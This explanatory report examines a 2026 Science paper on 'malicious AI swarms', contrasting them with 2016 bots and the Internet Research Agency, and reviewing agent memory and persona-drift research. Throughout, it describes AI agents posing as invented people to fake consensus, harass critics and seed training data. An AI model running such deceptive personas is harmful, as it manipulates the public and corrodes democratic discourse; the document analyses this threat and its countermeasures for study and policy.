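# How the January 2026 Science paper distinguishes AI persona swarms from earlier botnets

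## What the paper says a swarm is

A malicious AI swarm is a group of online accounts that artificial intelligence runs, with little human help, to manipulate people. The term comes from a paper published in *Science* on 22 January 2026, which explains it largely by contrast with older influence operations, meaning organised attempts to shift public opinion or behaviour, usually from a hidden source. In the operations made famous around the 2016 US election, either simple software posted the same message from many accounts or paid staff wrote the posts themselves. In a swarm, each account would keep one invented identity for as long as the operation lasts, remember its earlier conversations and phrase things in its own way. The accounts would still pursue a common goal, and would change their approach as people reacted to them.

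*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026) is by Schroeder, Cha and 20 colleagues. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, a research scientist at the Norwegian institute SINTEF, and Jonas Kunst, a professor of communication at BI Norwegian Business School, contributed equally. The other authors include the computer scientist Filippo Menczer, who studies social media bots; the psychologists Sander van der Linden and Gordon Pennycook, who work on misinformation; the philosopher Nick Bostrom; the AI critic Gary Marcus; Audrey Tang of Taiwan's foreign ministry; and Maria Ressa, who heads the Philippine news site Rappler. Ressa also founded a data forensics consultancy, which the paper lists as an interest. The group released a preprint, a public draft that precedes journal publication, in May 2025.

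*Science* published the final text as a Policy Forum, which affects how much weight to give its claims. Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts read all 220 Policy Forums from 2011 to 2015 for *Engaging policy in science writing*, which quotes the publisher's guidance to authors. Under that guidance, a Policy Forum analyses what recent research implies for policy or discusses where science and society meet. It can include opinion if its authors acknowledge other views. Many of these articles, but not all, go through outside peer review.

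The swarm paper is an argued article. It reports no experiment, and its authors neither built a swarm nor measured one in the wild. Over four pages, they reason from fifteen references, at least five of which list one of the 22 as an author, to a forecast. That is reasonable, since the people who did the research are well placed to say what it implies, but anyone who wants to know whether, for example, AI agents can coordinate without a leader has to go to the cited study. The paper is also a call to action. It takes a clear position and names who should act and what they should do, as did slightly under 27 per cent of the 220 articles that Ruhl and colleagues graded.

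### Bots, botnets and troll farms

On social media, a bot is an account that software operates, and a *botnet*, in the sense that matters here, is a group of accounts that software runs together. In computer security, the word means a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely, often without the owners noticing. A social media botnet doesn't require hijacking anyone's computer. Menczer uses the social media sense in *Swarms of AI bots can sway people’s beliefs*, where he describes "fox8", a network of over a thousand bots that he and his colleagues found promoting cryptocurrency scams in mid-2023.

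A troll farm is an organisation that pays people to post from fake accounts. The usual example is the Internet Research Agency (IRA) of St Petersburg, which targeted Americans around the 2016 election. Botnets and troll farms are both forms of *coordinated inauthentic behaviour*, the general term for accounts working together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected.

Schroeder and colleagues use these words a little loosely. They call the IRA's 2016 Twitter campaign a "state-backed, human-driven botnet", which conflates a troll farm with a botnet. As a result, their contrast with swarms mixes the weaknesses of two older kinds of operation. Rigid scripts and copying and pasting are weaknesses of crude software, while slowness and expense are weaknesses of paid staff. A swarm could therefore be a great improvement on crude software and a much smaller one on paid staff.

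In their account, operators of earlier botnets used repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts to inflate how often a message appeared and how much engagement it got (such as likes, replies, shares and clicks). For example, a few hundred accounts might post the same slogan on the same afternoon, then like and share one another's posts. The platform's ranking algorithm would count those reactions, treat the slogan as popular and show it to people who follow none of the accounts. This method is vulnerable because investigators can look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent.

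The preprint compares earlier botnets to a megaphone and swarms to an adaptive conversationalist. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, an essay for a general audience, co-authors Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst keep the megaphone but call the swarm a "coordinated social organism". Schroeder said in a 2026 University of British Columbia release, *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy*, that "Instead of repeating a script, swarms iterate". They try many versions of a message on an audience, measure the responses and push the versions that did best.

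Combining two technologies makes such a swarm conceivable. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to write and converse. An AI agent is a program in which an LLM chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, often with a store of memory. An LLM alone can keep producing new wording, but an agent can also decide whom to answer, look up what it told them last week, and pass a message to another agent.

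### The five conditions

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that meets five conditions.

1. It maintains persistent identities and memory. Each account presents a *persona*, an invented person with a name, a history, opinions and a manner of writing, and the agent behind the account keeps a record to draw on. A persona who mentioned two sons to a gardening group in March still has two sons in June.
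2. It coordinates towards shared objectives while varying tone and content. Both halves count. A hundred accounts that paste one text have a shared objective and no variety, while a hundred chatbots that talk about whatever comes up have variety and no objective.
3. It adapts in real time to engagement, platform cues and human responses. Platform cues would include signs that the recommendation system is promoting a post or burying it. Human responses are what people actually write back, which an LLM can take in as ordinary language.
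4. It operates with minimal human oversight. Somebody sets the goal and perhaps looks in from time to time, and the agents handle the daily work of choosing whom to approach and what to write.
5. It can deploy across platforms, so that the same campaign might run on a microblogging site, in private groups and under news articles.

The conditions don't specify how many agents make a set, how long an identity has to last, or how little oversight counts as minimal. That is forgivable in a four-page article, but it leaves a lot of room for dispute over whether a real campaign qualifies. Under the definition, a swarm *maintains*, *coordinates*, *adapts* and *operates*, but it only *can* deploy across platforms, so an operation that stayed on one site would still qualify if it had the ability to move. In two press releases, the Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*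 and the University of Konstanz's *The next generation of disinformation* (2026), "can" governs all five conditions. That makes the test a good deal easier to pass, because a system would qualify by having abilities it never used.

None of the five conditions requires lying, either, so a set of agents could meet all of them while openly disclosing what it was. The authors allow for benign uses, such as AI tools that help people take part in civic debate when they have little time or don't speak the language, provided the tools disclose what they are and don't impersonate anyone. The five conditions therefore describe how a swarm works, while the word "malicious" adds deception and the intent to manipulate.

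Later writers have changed the list. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), an October paper about Africa, defines a swarm by multiplicity, coordination, persistence, adaptation and "collective agency". Under this definition, humans can still direct a swarm, but it must need less continuous human direction than a conventional operation.

### The five advances

After the definition, the paper lists five advances that the authors think now matter for influence operations. This list is different from the one in the definition, though the two look similar.

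It begins with a shift from central command to fluid coordination. One adversary could run thousands of personas, and each agent would adjust to its surroundings and synchronise only occasionally with a central node. Schroeder and colleagues speculate that if groups of agents developed their own norms and division of labour, investigators could no longer just trace orders back to whoever gave them, and would have to work out how the group as a whole behaves.

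Agents can also map and infiltrate communities. They can use software that charts who is connected to whom, find the groups most open to a message, and win followers there with appeals in the group's own idiom. Another capability is human-level mimicry, which includes photorealistic profile pictures, slang that suits the setting, and irregular posting times. The authors link this mimicry to detection because older detectors caught "copy-paste" bots by how they acted in sync.

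The fourth is self-optimisation. An A/B test shows two versions of a message to comparable audiences to see which gets the stronger response. With enough data coming back, a swarm might run millions of very small A/B tests and spread each winning version to all its agents far faster than a human team could. The last is round-the-clock presence. Because agents don't need sleep and don't quit, a campaign could settle into a community and stay there, gradually changing what people talk about and eventually, the authors suggest, the community's language, symbols and identity.

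Some of these advances match conditions in the definition. Fluid coordination corresponds to shared objectives, and self-optimisation to real-time adaptation. Round-the-clock presence roughly corresponds to persistent identity, though an account can post at all hours and remember nothing. No advance matches the condition of working across platforms. Minimal oversight has no matching advance either, and seems more like a result of the advances combined. The definition leaves out two advances, mapping communities and human-level mimicry.

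The definition's omission of mimicry is surprising, because mimicry dominates the public versions of the argument. The Max Planck Society lists "No more 'copy-paste bots'" among its headline points, and UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* opens its explanation with personas that imitate humans well enough to infiltrate online communities. Under the definition, though, agents with stilted prose and cartoon avatars would be a swarm if they met the five conditions, while fluent AI personas posting on a schedule set by a person would not. The requirement to vary tone and content partly covers mimicry, since varied text gets past a detector that looks for copies, but varied text can still sound machine-written.

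Harassment appears on neither list. Schroeder and colleagues discuss it among the harms. Thousands of personas could direct tailored abuse at a politician, journalist or whistleblower and adapt to the target's responses, while appearing to be a spontaneous outburst. Harassment is one possible use of a swarm, but human trolls do it too, so an abusive campaign is weak evidence of a swarm.

### Botnet, troll farm and swarm compared

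The paper contrasts swarms with two older kinds of operation, botnets and troll farms. The entries below cover them separately and describe typical cases, though individual operations differ.

| Condition | Automated botnet | Troll farm | Malicious AI swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity and memory | Weak: thin profiles, no memory of conversations | Yes, as far as staff keep track | Yes, in stored memory |
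| Shared goal with varied tone and content | Shared goal, but copied or templated text | Yes, within the limits of what staff can write | Yes, with new text for each post |
| Real-time adaptation | Little: somebody has to rewrite the script | Yes, at human speed | Yes, at machine speed |
| Minimal human oversight | Partly: software posts, people script and schedule | No: people do the work | Yes |
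| Can work across platforms | Possible, usually with separate scripts | Yes, with more staff | Yes |

A swarm differs from an automated botnet on nearly every row, but it differs sharply from a troll farm only on human oversight. A paid troll can also keep up a character, hold a conversation, notice that a joke fell flat and try another. In a swarm, AI agents do this work, which changes how fast it goes, what it costs and how many accounts can do it at once. Schroeder and colleagues more or less accept this when they use the IRA to show how cost, cadence and iteration limit any operation that people run by hand. Their claim about troll farms is thus mainly about quantity. It could still be a large claim, since a thousandfold drop in the price of something often changes how people use it, but it needs a different kind of evidence from the claim about copy-paste bots. Showing that agents can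 do things the old software couldn't is enough for the claim about bots, while the claim about troll farms requires evidence that speed and price were what limited them.

Many real operations would not fit neatly into one column. If a troll farm's staff draft their posts with a chatbot, they write faster, but the same people still manage them. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* allows for such cases by distinguishing swarms from both human-led campaigns that use generative AI and coordinated synthetic personas, on the grounds that neither scale nor AI-written content is the defining feature of a swarm.

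### Which claims are projections

Schroeder and colleagues say they distinguish documented trends from projections, and their verbs mostly show which is which. The documented items are LLM text that people rate as more human-like than text by human writers, laboratory studies in which LLMs shifted deep-seated beliefs, deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and fabricated news outlets. These all involve AI-made content or AI persuasion, but none is a swarm by their definition.

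The paper describes the swarm mostly as a possibility. An adversary "could" operate thousands of personas, swarms "may" become increasingly self-optimising, and the paper introduces the agent societies with an "if". The authors call the harms to democracy "conditional claims", more likely to materialise where platforms reward engagement over authenticity. They also name trends that might soften the damage, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified outlets.

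They aren't consistent about this. The paper's opening describes swarms as an emerging threat and as systems already able to coordinate autonomously, and the passages on mimicry and round-the-clock presence are mostly in the present tense. Marcus and colleagues go further in their essay, writing of "Today's swarms, now emerging" and assuring readers that the matter is not hypothetical. Their first example is a Russia-linked bot farm with 968 accounts on X, which the US Department of Justice said in July 2024 it had disrupted. But the essay gives no sign that those accounts remembered anything, adapted to anyone or ran without supervision, so the example supports the claim that propagandists use AI but offers little evidence that swarms exist.

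Other statements from the time of publication are more careful. UBC said that full-scale swarms "remain theoretical", and reported that Kunst told its computer science department, "We're not predicting outcomes, but the capability curve is clear." Nine months later, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* still described the components as emerging and said nobody had yet proved that fully autonomous swarms were in wide use. The *Science* paper, too, is most fairly read as a forecast about a combination of abilities, with a good deal stronger evidence for the separate abilities than for the combination.

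### Synthetic consensus and the other harms

The main harm in the forecast is *synthetic consensus*, the false appearance that many independent people agree. Personas would make the same claim in largely unconnected communities, and other personas would like the posts. A reader would then see what look like people with quite different politics independently reaching the same view. According to Schroeder and colleagues, people update their opinions based more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence, so the apparent agreement can sway even someone who doubts the claim.

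The paper connects fake agreement to the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the combined judgement of many people can be better than that of experts. This effect depends on people judging independently. If a thousand people guess separately, their errors tend to cancel out, but if one operator supplies all the guesses, that operator's error stays in the average. The paper acknowledges that rudimentary botnets already repeat messages to fake agreement, but claims that swarms could do so with more sophistication and awareness of context.

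According to the paper, swarms could also give separate communities different versions of events. They could fill the web with text for the crawlers that collect AI training data, so that later language models absorb it ("LLM grooming"), a tactic the authors think the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network of websites already uses. They could harass critics until they leave public life, and make other people so unsure who is real that they retreat into private groups or trust only those who are already famous. The most extreme harms are targeted voter suppression and a slow campaign of doubt about courts and electoral commissions, which could make postponing an election start to look acceptable. Most of the proposed remedies target coordination and the cost of fake accounts, so nobody has to judge what is true. Platforms would monitor continuously for statistically improbable coordination, under public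 audit, and test their detectors on simulated networks. Users could switch on "AI shields" that label or hide suspect posts. Stronger proof that an account belongs to a person would make fake accounts more expensive, ideally without forcing dissidents to post under their real names. An independent "AI Influence Observatory" would publish verified incident reports, researchers would get access to platform data, and new rules would reduce the money that platforms and private sellers make from fake engagement. The authors also consider AI agents that post openly labelled counter-messages, but call them perhaps the most perilous countermeasure because a government could use the same tools to suppress dissent.

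## The bots and troll farms of 2016

Software ran some of the fake accounts that took part in the online argument over the 2016 US election, and the IRA's paid staff ran others. The two kinds of account worked very differently, but Schroeder and colleagues join them in the phrase "human-driven botnet". The phrase is partly justified, since the IRA probably used some automated accounts alongside its staff.

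### What the automated accounts did

*Social Bots* (2023), a handbook chapter, defines a social bot as an account that algorithms control "in part". An account can therefore count as a bot even if a person writes its posts and software only distributes them.

Most bot software in 2016 was simple. Bessi and Ferrara (2016), in *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, looked at several ready-made bot programs available online. These could search Twitter for a phrase or hashtag and repost the results, reply automatically to posts that met set conditions, follow people who used certain words, and store posts to release later. Companies also offered such services for a monthly fee, so operators didn't need to know how to program.

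Nearly all of these functions are rules of the form "if this appears, do that". If an operator sets a hundred accounts to repost the same hashtag, a message containing it gets a hundred reposts within minutes, without anyone reading it first. Spammers exploited this by adding popular hashtags to unrelated advertisements, which the bots then reposted to their own followers. A few companies sold conversational chatbots for Twitter, but bots were usually used for copying, mass reposting and scheduling.

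### How many bots there were

Bessi and Ferrara also made one of the best-known estimates of how much of the election discussion came from bots. Using 23 search terms, such as #trump2016 and #imwithher, they collected 20.7 million tweets from nearly 2.8 million users between 16 September and 21 October 2016. They ran the most active accounts through BotOrNot, a detection tool later renamed Botometer. Ferrara helped build the tool, as did Menczer, who co-wrote the swarm paper.

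The tool's makers trained it on accounts that people had labelled as bots or humans. It computes more than a thousand features of an account and gives a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more bot-like accounts. The strongest clues included an uncustomised profile, missing location data, very frequent posting, and a high proportion of reposts. Bessi and Ferrara counted any account above 0.5 as a bot.

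Twitter's limits on data requests made it impractical to test every account, so Bessi and Ferrara tested the 50,000 busiest, which were about 2 per cent of the users but had written about 60 per cent of the tweets. Of the accounts tested, 7,183 scored above the threshold for bots. From this sample, they estimated that about 400,000 bots, nearly 15 per cent of users, had produced 19 per cent of the tweets.

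The scaling-up is weak because it assumes that someone who tweeted once about a debate was as likely to be a bot as one of the heaviest posters, even though heavy posting was one of the clues that an account was a bot. The figure for tweets is more reliable. The 7,183 flagged accounts wrote 2.3 million tweets, about 11 per cent of the collection, so bots wrote at least that share if the tool labelled these accounts correctly.

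The main dispute is whether the bot-detection tool had classified accounts correctly. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The false positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested a later version on 4,134 accounts already known to be human or bot, including those of members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and self-declared bots. They then reweighted the sample so that 15 per cent of accounts were bots, a common assumption about Twitter. At a strict threshold of 0.76, 41 per cent of the accounts the tool flagged were people, and it missed about 80 per cent of the bots.

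Part of the trouble is that any detector's flags become less reliable as bots become rarer. Suppose a tool catches 80 per cent of bots and wrongly flags 10 per cent of people. If 150 of 1,000 accounts are bots, it will flag 120 bots and 85 people, which is poor but usable. If only 20 are bots, it will flag 16 bots and 98 people. Whether most of the flags are correct therefore depends on how common bots are, which is what the researcher was trying to find out.

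Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, call this circular reasoning. They also inspected flagged accounts individually. None of the 109 supposed bots they examined among the followers of German political parties was a bot. Of 121 supposed bots from a study of vaccine tweets, 116 were people with no sign of automation, many of them doctors and academics posting under their own names. The other five used some harmless automation, such as a feed of job advertisements. When they ran the tool on members of Congress in April 2018, with the same 0.5 threshold that Bessi and Ferrara had used, it classed 47 per cent of them as bots.

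The makers of Botometer replied to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser that some of the German politicians might have automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians the tool had wrongly flagged as bots and found one whose account might have been automated. They also acknowledged that a newer version of the tool performed better.

Neither pair of critics rechecked the 2016 accounts. Many of the errors they found involved accounts that had gone quiet or posted only once, which can't explain mistakes among the 50,000 busiest. But the tool also misclassifies very active people. In a study of the face-mask debate that Gallwitz and Kreil cite, the researchers manually checked 500 accounts and found no bots, though Botometer had flagged 29, many of which belonged to what the researchers called "hyper-active tweeters". Elections attract many such users. Bessi and Ferrara's own data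 also give some reason to suspect that some of their suspected bots were people. Those accounts posted 1,000 to 2,000 tweets an hour in an ordinary week, but as many as 10,000 an hour after debates. Bots reposting busier hashtags might do that, and so might excited partisans.

The estimate of 400,000 bots is therefore unreliable, and probably too high. But Gallwitz and Kreil seem too skeptical in concluding that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. Twitter, which had internal data that outside researchers lacked, reported 50,258 automated accounts that it believed were linked to Russia and that had tweeted about the election. For the comparison with swarms, the number of automated accounts matters less than their abilities, and most of them followed fixed rules.

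### Inside the Internet Research Agency

The IRA operated from 2013 to 2023 under Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to the Kremlin who also ran the Wagner mercenary group. The fullest official account is volume 2 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, published in October 2019. The committee had data from the platforms and two reports it had commissioned from outside researchers in 2018. Renée DiResta of the cybersecurity company New Knowledge led one team, and Philip Howard of Oxford and John Kelly of the analytics firm Graphika led the other. The committee relied mostly on former employees, leaked documents and a US criminal indictment to describe life inside the building, so those details are less certain than the counts of posts.

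About 400 people worked at the Internet Research Agency in 2015, in 12-hour shifts, by one journalist's estimate. Its department for the United States existed by April 2014 and had more than 80 employees by July 2016. The department ran day and night shifts to match American time zones, and managers circulated lists of US holidays so that the fake American accounts would post suitable content on those days. In June 2014, two employees travelled through nine states to gather intelligence. Others studied tens of thousands of online comments to learn how Americans argue.

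Each morning the staff received "technical tasks" that set out the day's themes and the conclusion readers should reach, and employees then wrote the posts in their own words. Ludmila Savchuk, who worked there, described a quota per shift of five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts. A former employee said that the ordinary posts might be about baking cakes or favourite music, with a political one slipped in every now and then.

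Pay depended partly on the skill needed to keep up a particular persona. Two former employees said ordinary work paid about $700 a month and English-language trolls earned up to $1,000, and another said the Facebook department paid double. The committee puts the agency's operating costs at about $1.25 million a month, but this overstates the cost of the American campaign because the figure, taken from the indictment, covers Project Lakhta, a larger set of operations inside Russia and abroad. Eighty trolls at $1,000 each would have cost $80,000 a month in wages, or perhaps twice that, before managers, rent and equipment.

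The agency had begun on Twitter with Russian audiences, and it added English-language accounts for Americans in 2013. According to Howard and Kelly's team, it later expanded to YouTube, Instagram and Facebook. It eventually had more than 3,800 Twitter accounts, 133 Instagram accounts, 81 Facebook pages and 17 YouTube channels. It did best on Instagram, with 187 million engagements compared with about 76 million on Facebook. It did badly on Reddit, where 662 of the 944 accounts that the company thought probably belonged to the IRA had earned no points from other users.

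IRA managers counted page views, clicks, comments, likes, reposts and changes in audience size, and used the results to adjust what the staff did. In spring 2015 the agency advertised free hot dogs to test whether staff in St Petersburg could draw a crowd in New York, and the response encouraged it to promote many more events on Facebook. A Texas activist advised an employee posing as an American to focus on "purple states", where either party might win. The committee also thinks that the agency used Reddit partly to try out material before posting it elsewhere. The IRA was learning from feedback, but engagement doesn't show that people were persuaded. Schroeder and colleagues cite research that found no detectable effect of the Twitter campaign on opinions or turnout.

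### Five types of troll

Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University sorted the IRA's English-language Twitter accounts by behaviour. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, their sample had 1,311 usernames and 1.875 million tweets from June 2015 to the end of 2017.

| Type | Accounts | Tweets | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right Troll | 617 | 663,740 | Backed Trump, attacked Democrats and moderate Republicans |
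| Left Troll | About 230 | 405,549 | Posted about race, gender and religion, attacked Clinton and other moderate Democrats |
| News Feed | About 54 | 567,846 | Posed as local news services and linked to real articles |
| Hashtag Gamer | More than 100 | Not given | Played Twitter word games, some of them political |
| Fearmonger | 122 | Over 10,000 | Spread a hoax about poisoned Thanksgiving turkeys |

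News Feed accounts posted about 10,500 tweets each on average, roughly ten times as many as Right Trolls. Over two and a half years, that is about eleven a day, which a person could manage without automation. The Fearmongers averaged fewer than a hundred tweets each and existed for a single hoax, so they resemble the disposable accounts of a botnet much more than the Right and Left Trolls do.

*Analysing user identity via time-sensitive semantic edit distance (t-SED)* (2019), which uses a larger release of the Clemson data, reports Linvill and Warren's view that Right Trolls imitated typical Trump supporters, while Left Trolls tried to split the Democratic Party and lower turnout among its voters. *Mapping the Russian Internet Troll Network on Twitter using a Predictive Model* (2024) describes a rival scheme that sorts behaviour into six forms of attack or support and a seventh category,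 camouflage, which fits the posts about cakes and music.

Linvill and Warren called the whole effort "industrial", a system of interchangeable parts in which each kind of account had its own job. Managers at the IRA arranged this division of labour within one campaign, whereas Schroeder and colleagues suggest that societies of AI agents might develop it.

### Were the trolls repetitive?

The IRA discouraged the copying that Schroeder and colleagues associate with older campaigns. It penalised employees it caught reusing earlier posts. Its best-known accounts were clearly distinct from one another.

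Jenna Abrams was an invented American woman with accounts on several platforms and more than 80,000 followers on Twitter. The Twitter account posted opinions on subjects from segregation to political correctness, and more than 40 US journalists cited it before Twitter removed it in late 2017. When Kelly mapped its followers, he found among them almost all of the activist right, a good part of the activist left, and some mainstream conservatives. Another account, @wokeluisa, claimed to belong to a Black political science student in New York. It had more than 50,000 followers, and its posts appeared in over two dozen news stories.

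TEN_GOP was a less developed persona, because it posed as the Tennessee Republican Party and had no life story. It still had a consistent voice and an audience that trusted it. When Twitter shut it down in August 2017, it had over 150,000 followers, while the party's real account had 13,400. The party had asked Twitter three times to remove it. Members of Donald Trump's circle, including his eldest son, had reposted its tweets.

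The operators of the Facebook pages were also patient. On "Army of Jesus", which had more than 216,000 followers, they spent the last week of October 2016 posting devotional messages. On 1 November they claimed that Hillary Clinton had approved removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance, and the next day they returned to devotional messages. Most of a page's posts could be harmless because they served to build an audience for the occasional political one.

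Most IRA accounts were less successful, however, and only 118 of those on Twitter, or about 3 per cent, passed 10,000 followers. Right Trolls usually gave few personal details, though they often had a profile picture of an attractive young woman. *Towards Understanding the Information Ecosystem Through the Lens of Multiple Web Communities* (2019) reports that some trolls "reset" themselves by deleting their old tweets and changing their names, rather than keeping a lasting identity. DiResta's team found a lot of plain reposting on Twitter, as well as bots that probably came from a bought or reused botnet. The committee thinks the IRA probably used automated accounts to spread selected messages. "Repetitive" is therefore a fair description of some of the Twitter campaign, but not of the accounts that made the IRA famous.

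### Which swarm conditions the trolls met

As far as readers could tell, the longest-lived personas met the condition of persistent identity. Their memory consisted of what the staff remembered or wrote down. Abrams and many of the Facebook pages also had matching accounts on other platforms.

The evidence that the 2016 operations pursued shared objectives in varied tones is very strong. In May 2016 the IRA used one Facebook page to call a protest against Islam outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and another to call a demonstration in the centre's defence at the same hour. Both groups turned up, and the advertising cost $200. Kelly found that a single computer had been running accounts on the political left and right. *Characterizing the 2016 Russian IRA Influence Campaign* (Badawy, Addawood and colleagues, 2018) found that the trolls similarly wrote about refugees, terrorism and Islam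 for conservatives, and about school shootings and the police for liberals.

The trolls adapted too, but only as fast as people could notice an event, decide what to say and write the posts. After Clinton fell ill at a memorial service in September 2016, IRA accounts tweeted hashtags about her health hundreds of times. Linvill noticed that the agency shifted its effort between left-wing and right-wing accounts from one hour to the next, depending on the news.

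They plainly failed the condition of minimal human oversight. According to documents that hackers leaked in 2014, each employee had to run ten Twitter accounts and six Facebook accounts, and to tweet 50 times a day. If that quota covered all ten Twitter accounts, each persona averaged five tweets a day. At ten Twitter personas per employee, a thousand personas would need 100 employees and ten thousand would need 1,000, more than twice the agency's entire estimated workforce in 2015. All of those employees would have to write convincing English and know which American arguments to join.

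The paper's contrast therefore fits the automated accounts of 2016 well. The IRA, however, had already shown that a fake American could stay in character for years and win a large following, so swarms differ from it mainly in cost, speed and number. They may also differ in quality, because an employee with sixteen accounts can't give each of them much attention, whereas a swarm could in principle give every persona its own agent.

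## Persistent identities and memory

Giving each persona its own agent would help an operator only if the agent could maintain the persona. Schroeder and colleagues list this ability first in their definition, as "persistent identities and memory". The phrase covers three separable things: an account that survives, a persona that stays consistent, and an agent that remembers past exchanges.

An account survives as long as the platform leaves it up and someone can still log in. A persona is consistent if it doesn't contradict itself, such as by hating its job in March and claiming in June to have always loved it. An agent has memory if it can pick up a conversation with someone it last spoke to three weeks ago. A simple bot that reposts a hashtag may have only a surviving account. A chatbot with a fixed character description also has a consistent persona, but it won't remember people it has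 talked to before. A human troll can maintain all three, as the staff behind Jenna Abrams did.

Platforms directly control only the account. If they remove it, the operator loses the account's followers but still has the persona's description and memories in its own files. The October 2026 paper *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* requires "persistent roles or identities" but does not list memory as a defining property. This definition is easier to meet, because an account could play the same part for a year without keeping any record of the people it had talked to.

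### How an agent remembers

An LLM on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Each time it writes, it works from a limited amount of text called the context window, which might hold its instructions, the persona's description and the latest messages. To remember earlier events, an agent therefore needs software that saves notes outside the model and copies a few useful ones back into the context window before the next reply.

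On agent memory, the *Science* paper cites *Generative Agents* (Park and colleagues, 2023), which describes a simulated town of 25 characters, each starting as a one-paragraph description. According to *LLMs Get a Life*, a summary of the work, the characters ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for two days. Each had a "memory stream", a plain-language list of everything it had done or seen others do. The list was too long for the context window, and would have made the model's responses less focused even if it had fitted, so the software scored every memory on three qualities.

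- Recency is highest for a memory the agent has just used, and decays exponentially from then on.
- Importance is a rating that the LLM itself gives the memory.
- Relevance is how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The software converts both into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculates their cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly the two lists point in the same direction.

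The software rescales each quality so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then adds them up, with weights *a*, *b* and *c* that set how much each one counts:

score = *a* × recency + *b* × importance + *c* × relevance

Suppose an agent has been chatting with a gardener called Ana, who now asks whether its tomatoes recovered. The agent has three memories of her, and all the weights are 1.

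| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks ago, told Ana that the tomatoes had blight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Yesterday, Ana mentioned that it was raining | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Two months ago, Ana said her father was in hospital | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The 0.2 for rain comes from the rescaling. If the raw similarities were 0.80 for the blight, 0.40 for the rain and 0.30 for the hospital, the rain would get (0.40 − 0.30) ÷ (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.2. The blight memory has the highest total, so the agent can answer consistently with what it told her before. If Ana had written that she was having a hard week, the hospital memory would have been most relevant. With relevance scores of 0, 0 and 1, the totals would be 1.0, 1.0 and 2.0, and the agent could ask how her father is.

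If a memory scores too low, the model never receives it, and the agent may contradict itself even though the memory is stored. People forget things too, so an occasional lapse wouldn't give an agent away. The town's characters also had a process called reflection, in which the LLM drew general conclusions from groups of memories. For example, it might conclude from several notes about hospital visits that "Ana is close to her father".

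This design is now three years old, but *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) still uses importance ratings and weighted retrieval. Models can now work with much more text at once. Some models from 2025 accept a million tokens (words or pieces of words), so a persona's short comments over many months might fit without retrieval. The town is good evidence that software can give an LLM a usable memory, but much weaker evidence about swarms, because its characters spent two days talking only to one another.

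### Whether personas stay consistent

An LLM can fail to keep up a persona even when everything about that persona is still in its context window. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven LLMs playing eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and Michael Scott from *The Office*, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life and opinions, and others were ordinary requests, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. Another LLM graded the replies for knowledge, style and staying in character.

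The models drifted from their personas in both settings, but much sooner with ordinary requests, where their grades were significantly worse by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, the grades were significantly worse only in the last rounds. The models went back to sounding like the default assistant rather than becoming erratic, and by the end there were 41 per cent fewer word patterns distinguishing a persona's answers from those of a model with no persona. Larger models drifted less, though even the largest drifted measurably. Every conversation fitted inside the model's context window, so lost text can't explain the drift.

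One proposed cause of persona drift is that the persona's description makes up a shrinking share of the text as a conversation grows, and so has less influence. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which reviews this research, cites a 2024 experiment that found significant drift within eight rounds.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, measured three kinds of consistency. They had three small open models play a student, a therapy patient and a chat partner in dialogues of 10 to 60 turns. An LLM judge checked whether each line agreed with the persona's description and with the persona's earlier lines, and whether the persona's beliefs stayed the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with earlier lines was above 0.9 in most cases, but agreement with the description ranged from 0.51 to 0.96. Models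 could thus avoid contradicting themselves while departing from their assigned persona. For example, simulated patients with depression tended to be "cured" after a few turns.

Extra training helped models stay in character. When Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded one model for lines that matched its persona, its score on that measure rose by 58.5 per cent in open conversation, 37.6 per cent when playing patients and 20.6 per cent when playing students, and stayed high in longer dialogues. *Point of Order* (2025), which simulated civic meetings, reported a more modest improvement, with extra training cutting average drift on one measure from 0.128 to 0.080 and reducing it in 12 of 18 comparisons.

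Other researchers have measured drift in the assistant character that companies train into their models, which is less directly relevant to invented people. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 long working sessions, mostly programming, from 29 donors. It tested 23 models on one representative session, and 17 became less assistant-like by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The change often came early instead of building up. A single short reminder reversed it in nearly all the models measured, although control tests suggested that part of the effect came from the interruption itself. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each topic. Models drifted only slightly in conversations about coding or writing, but they drifted far in those about emotional problems or whether AI is self-aware.

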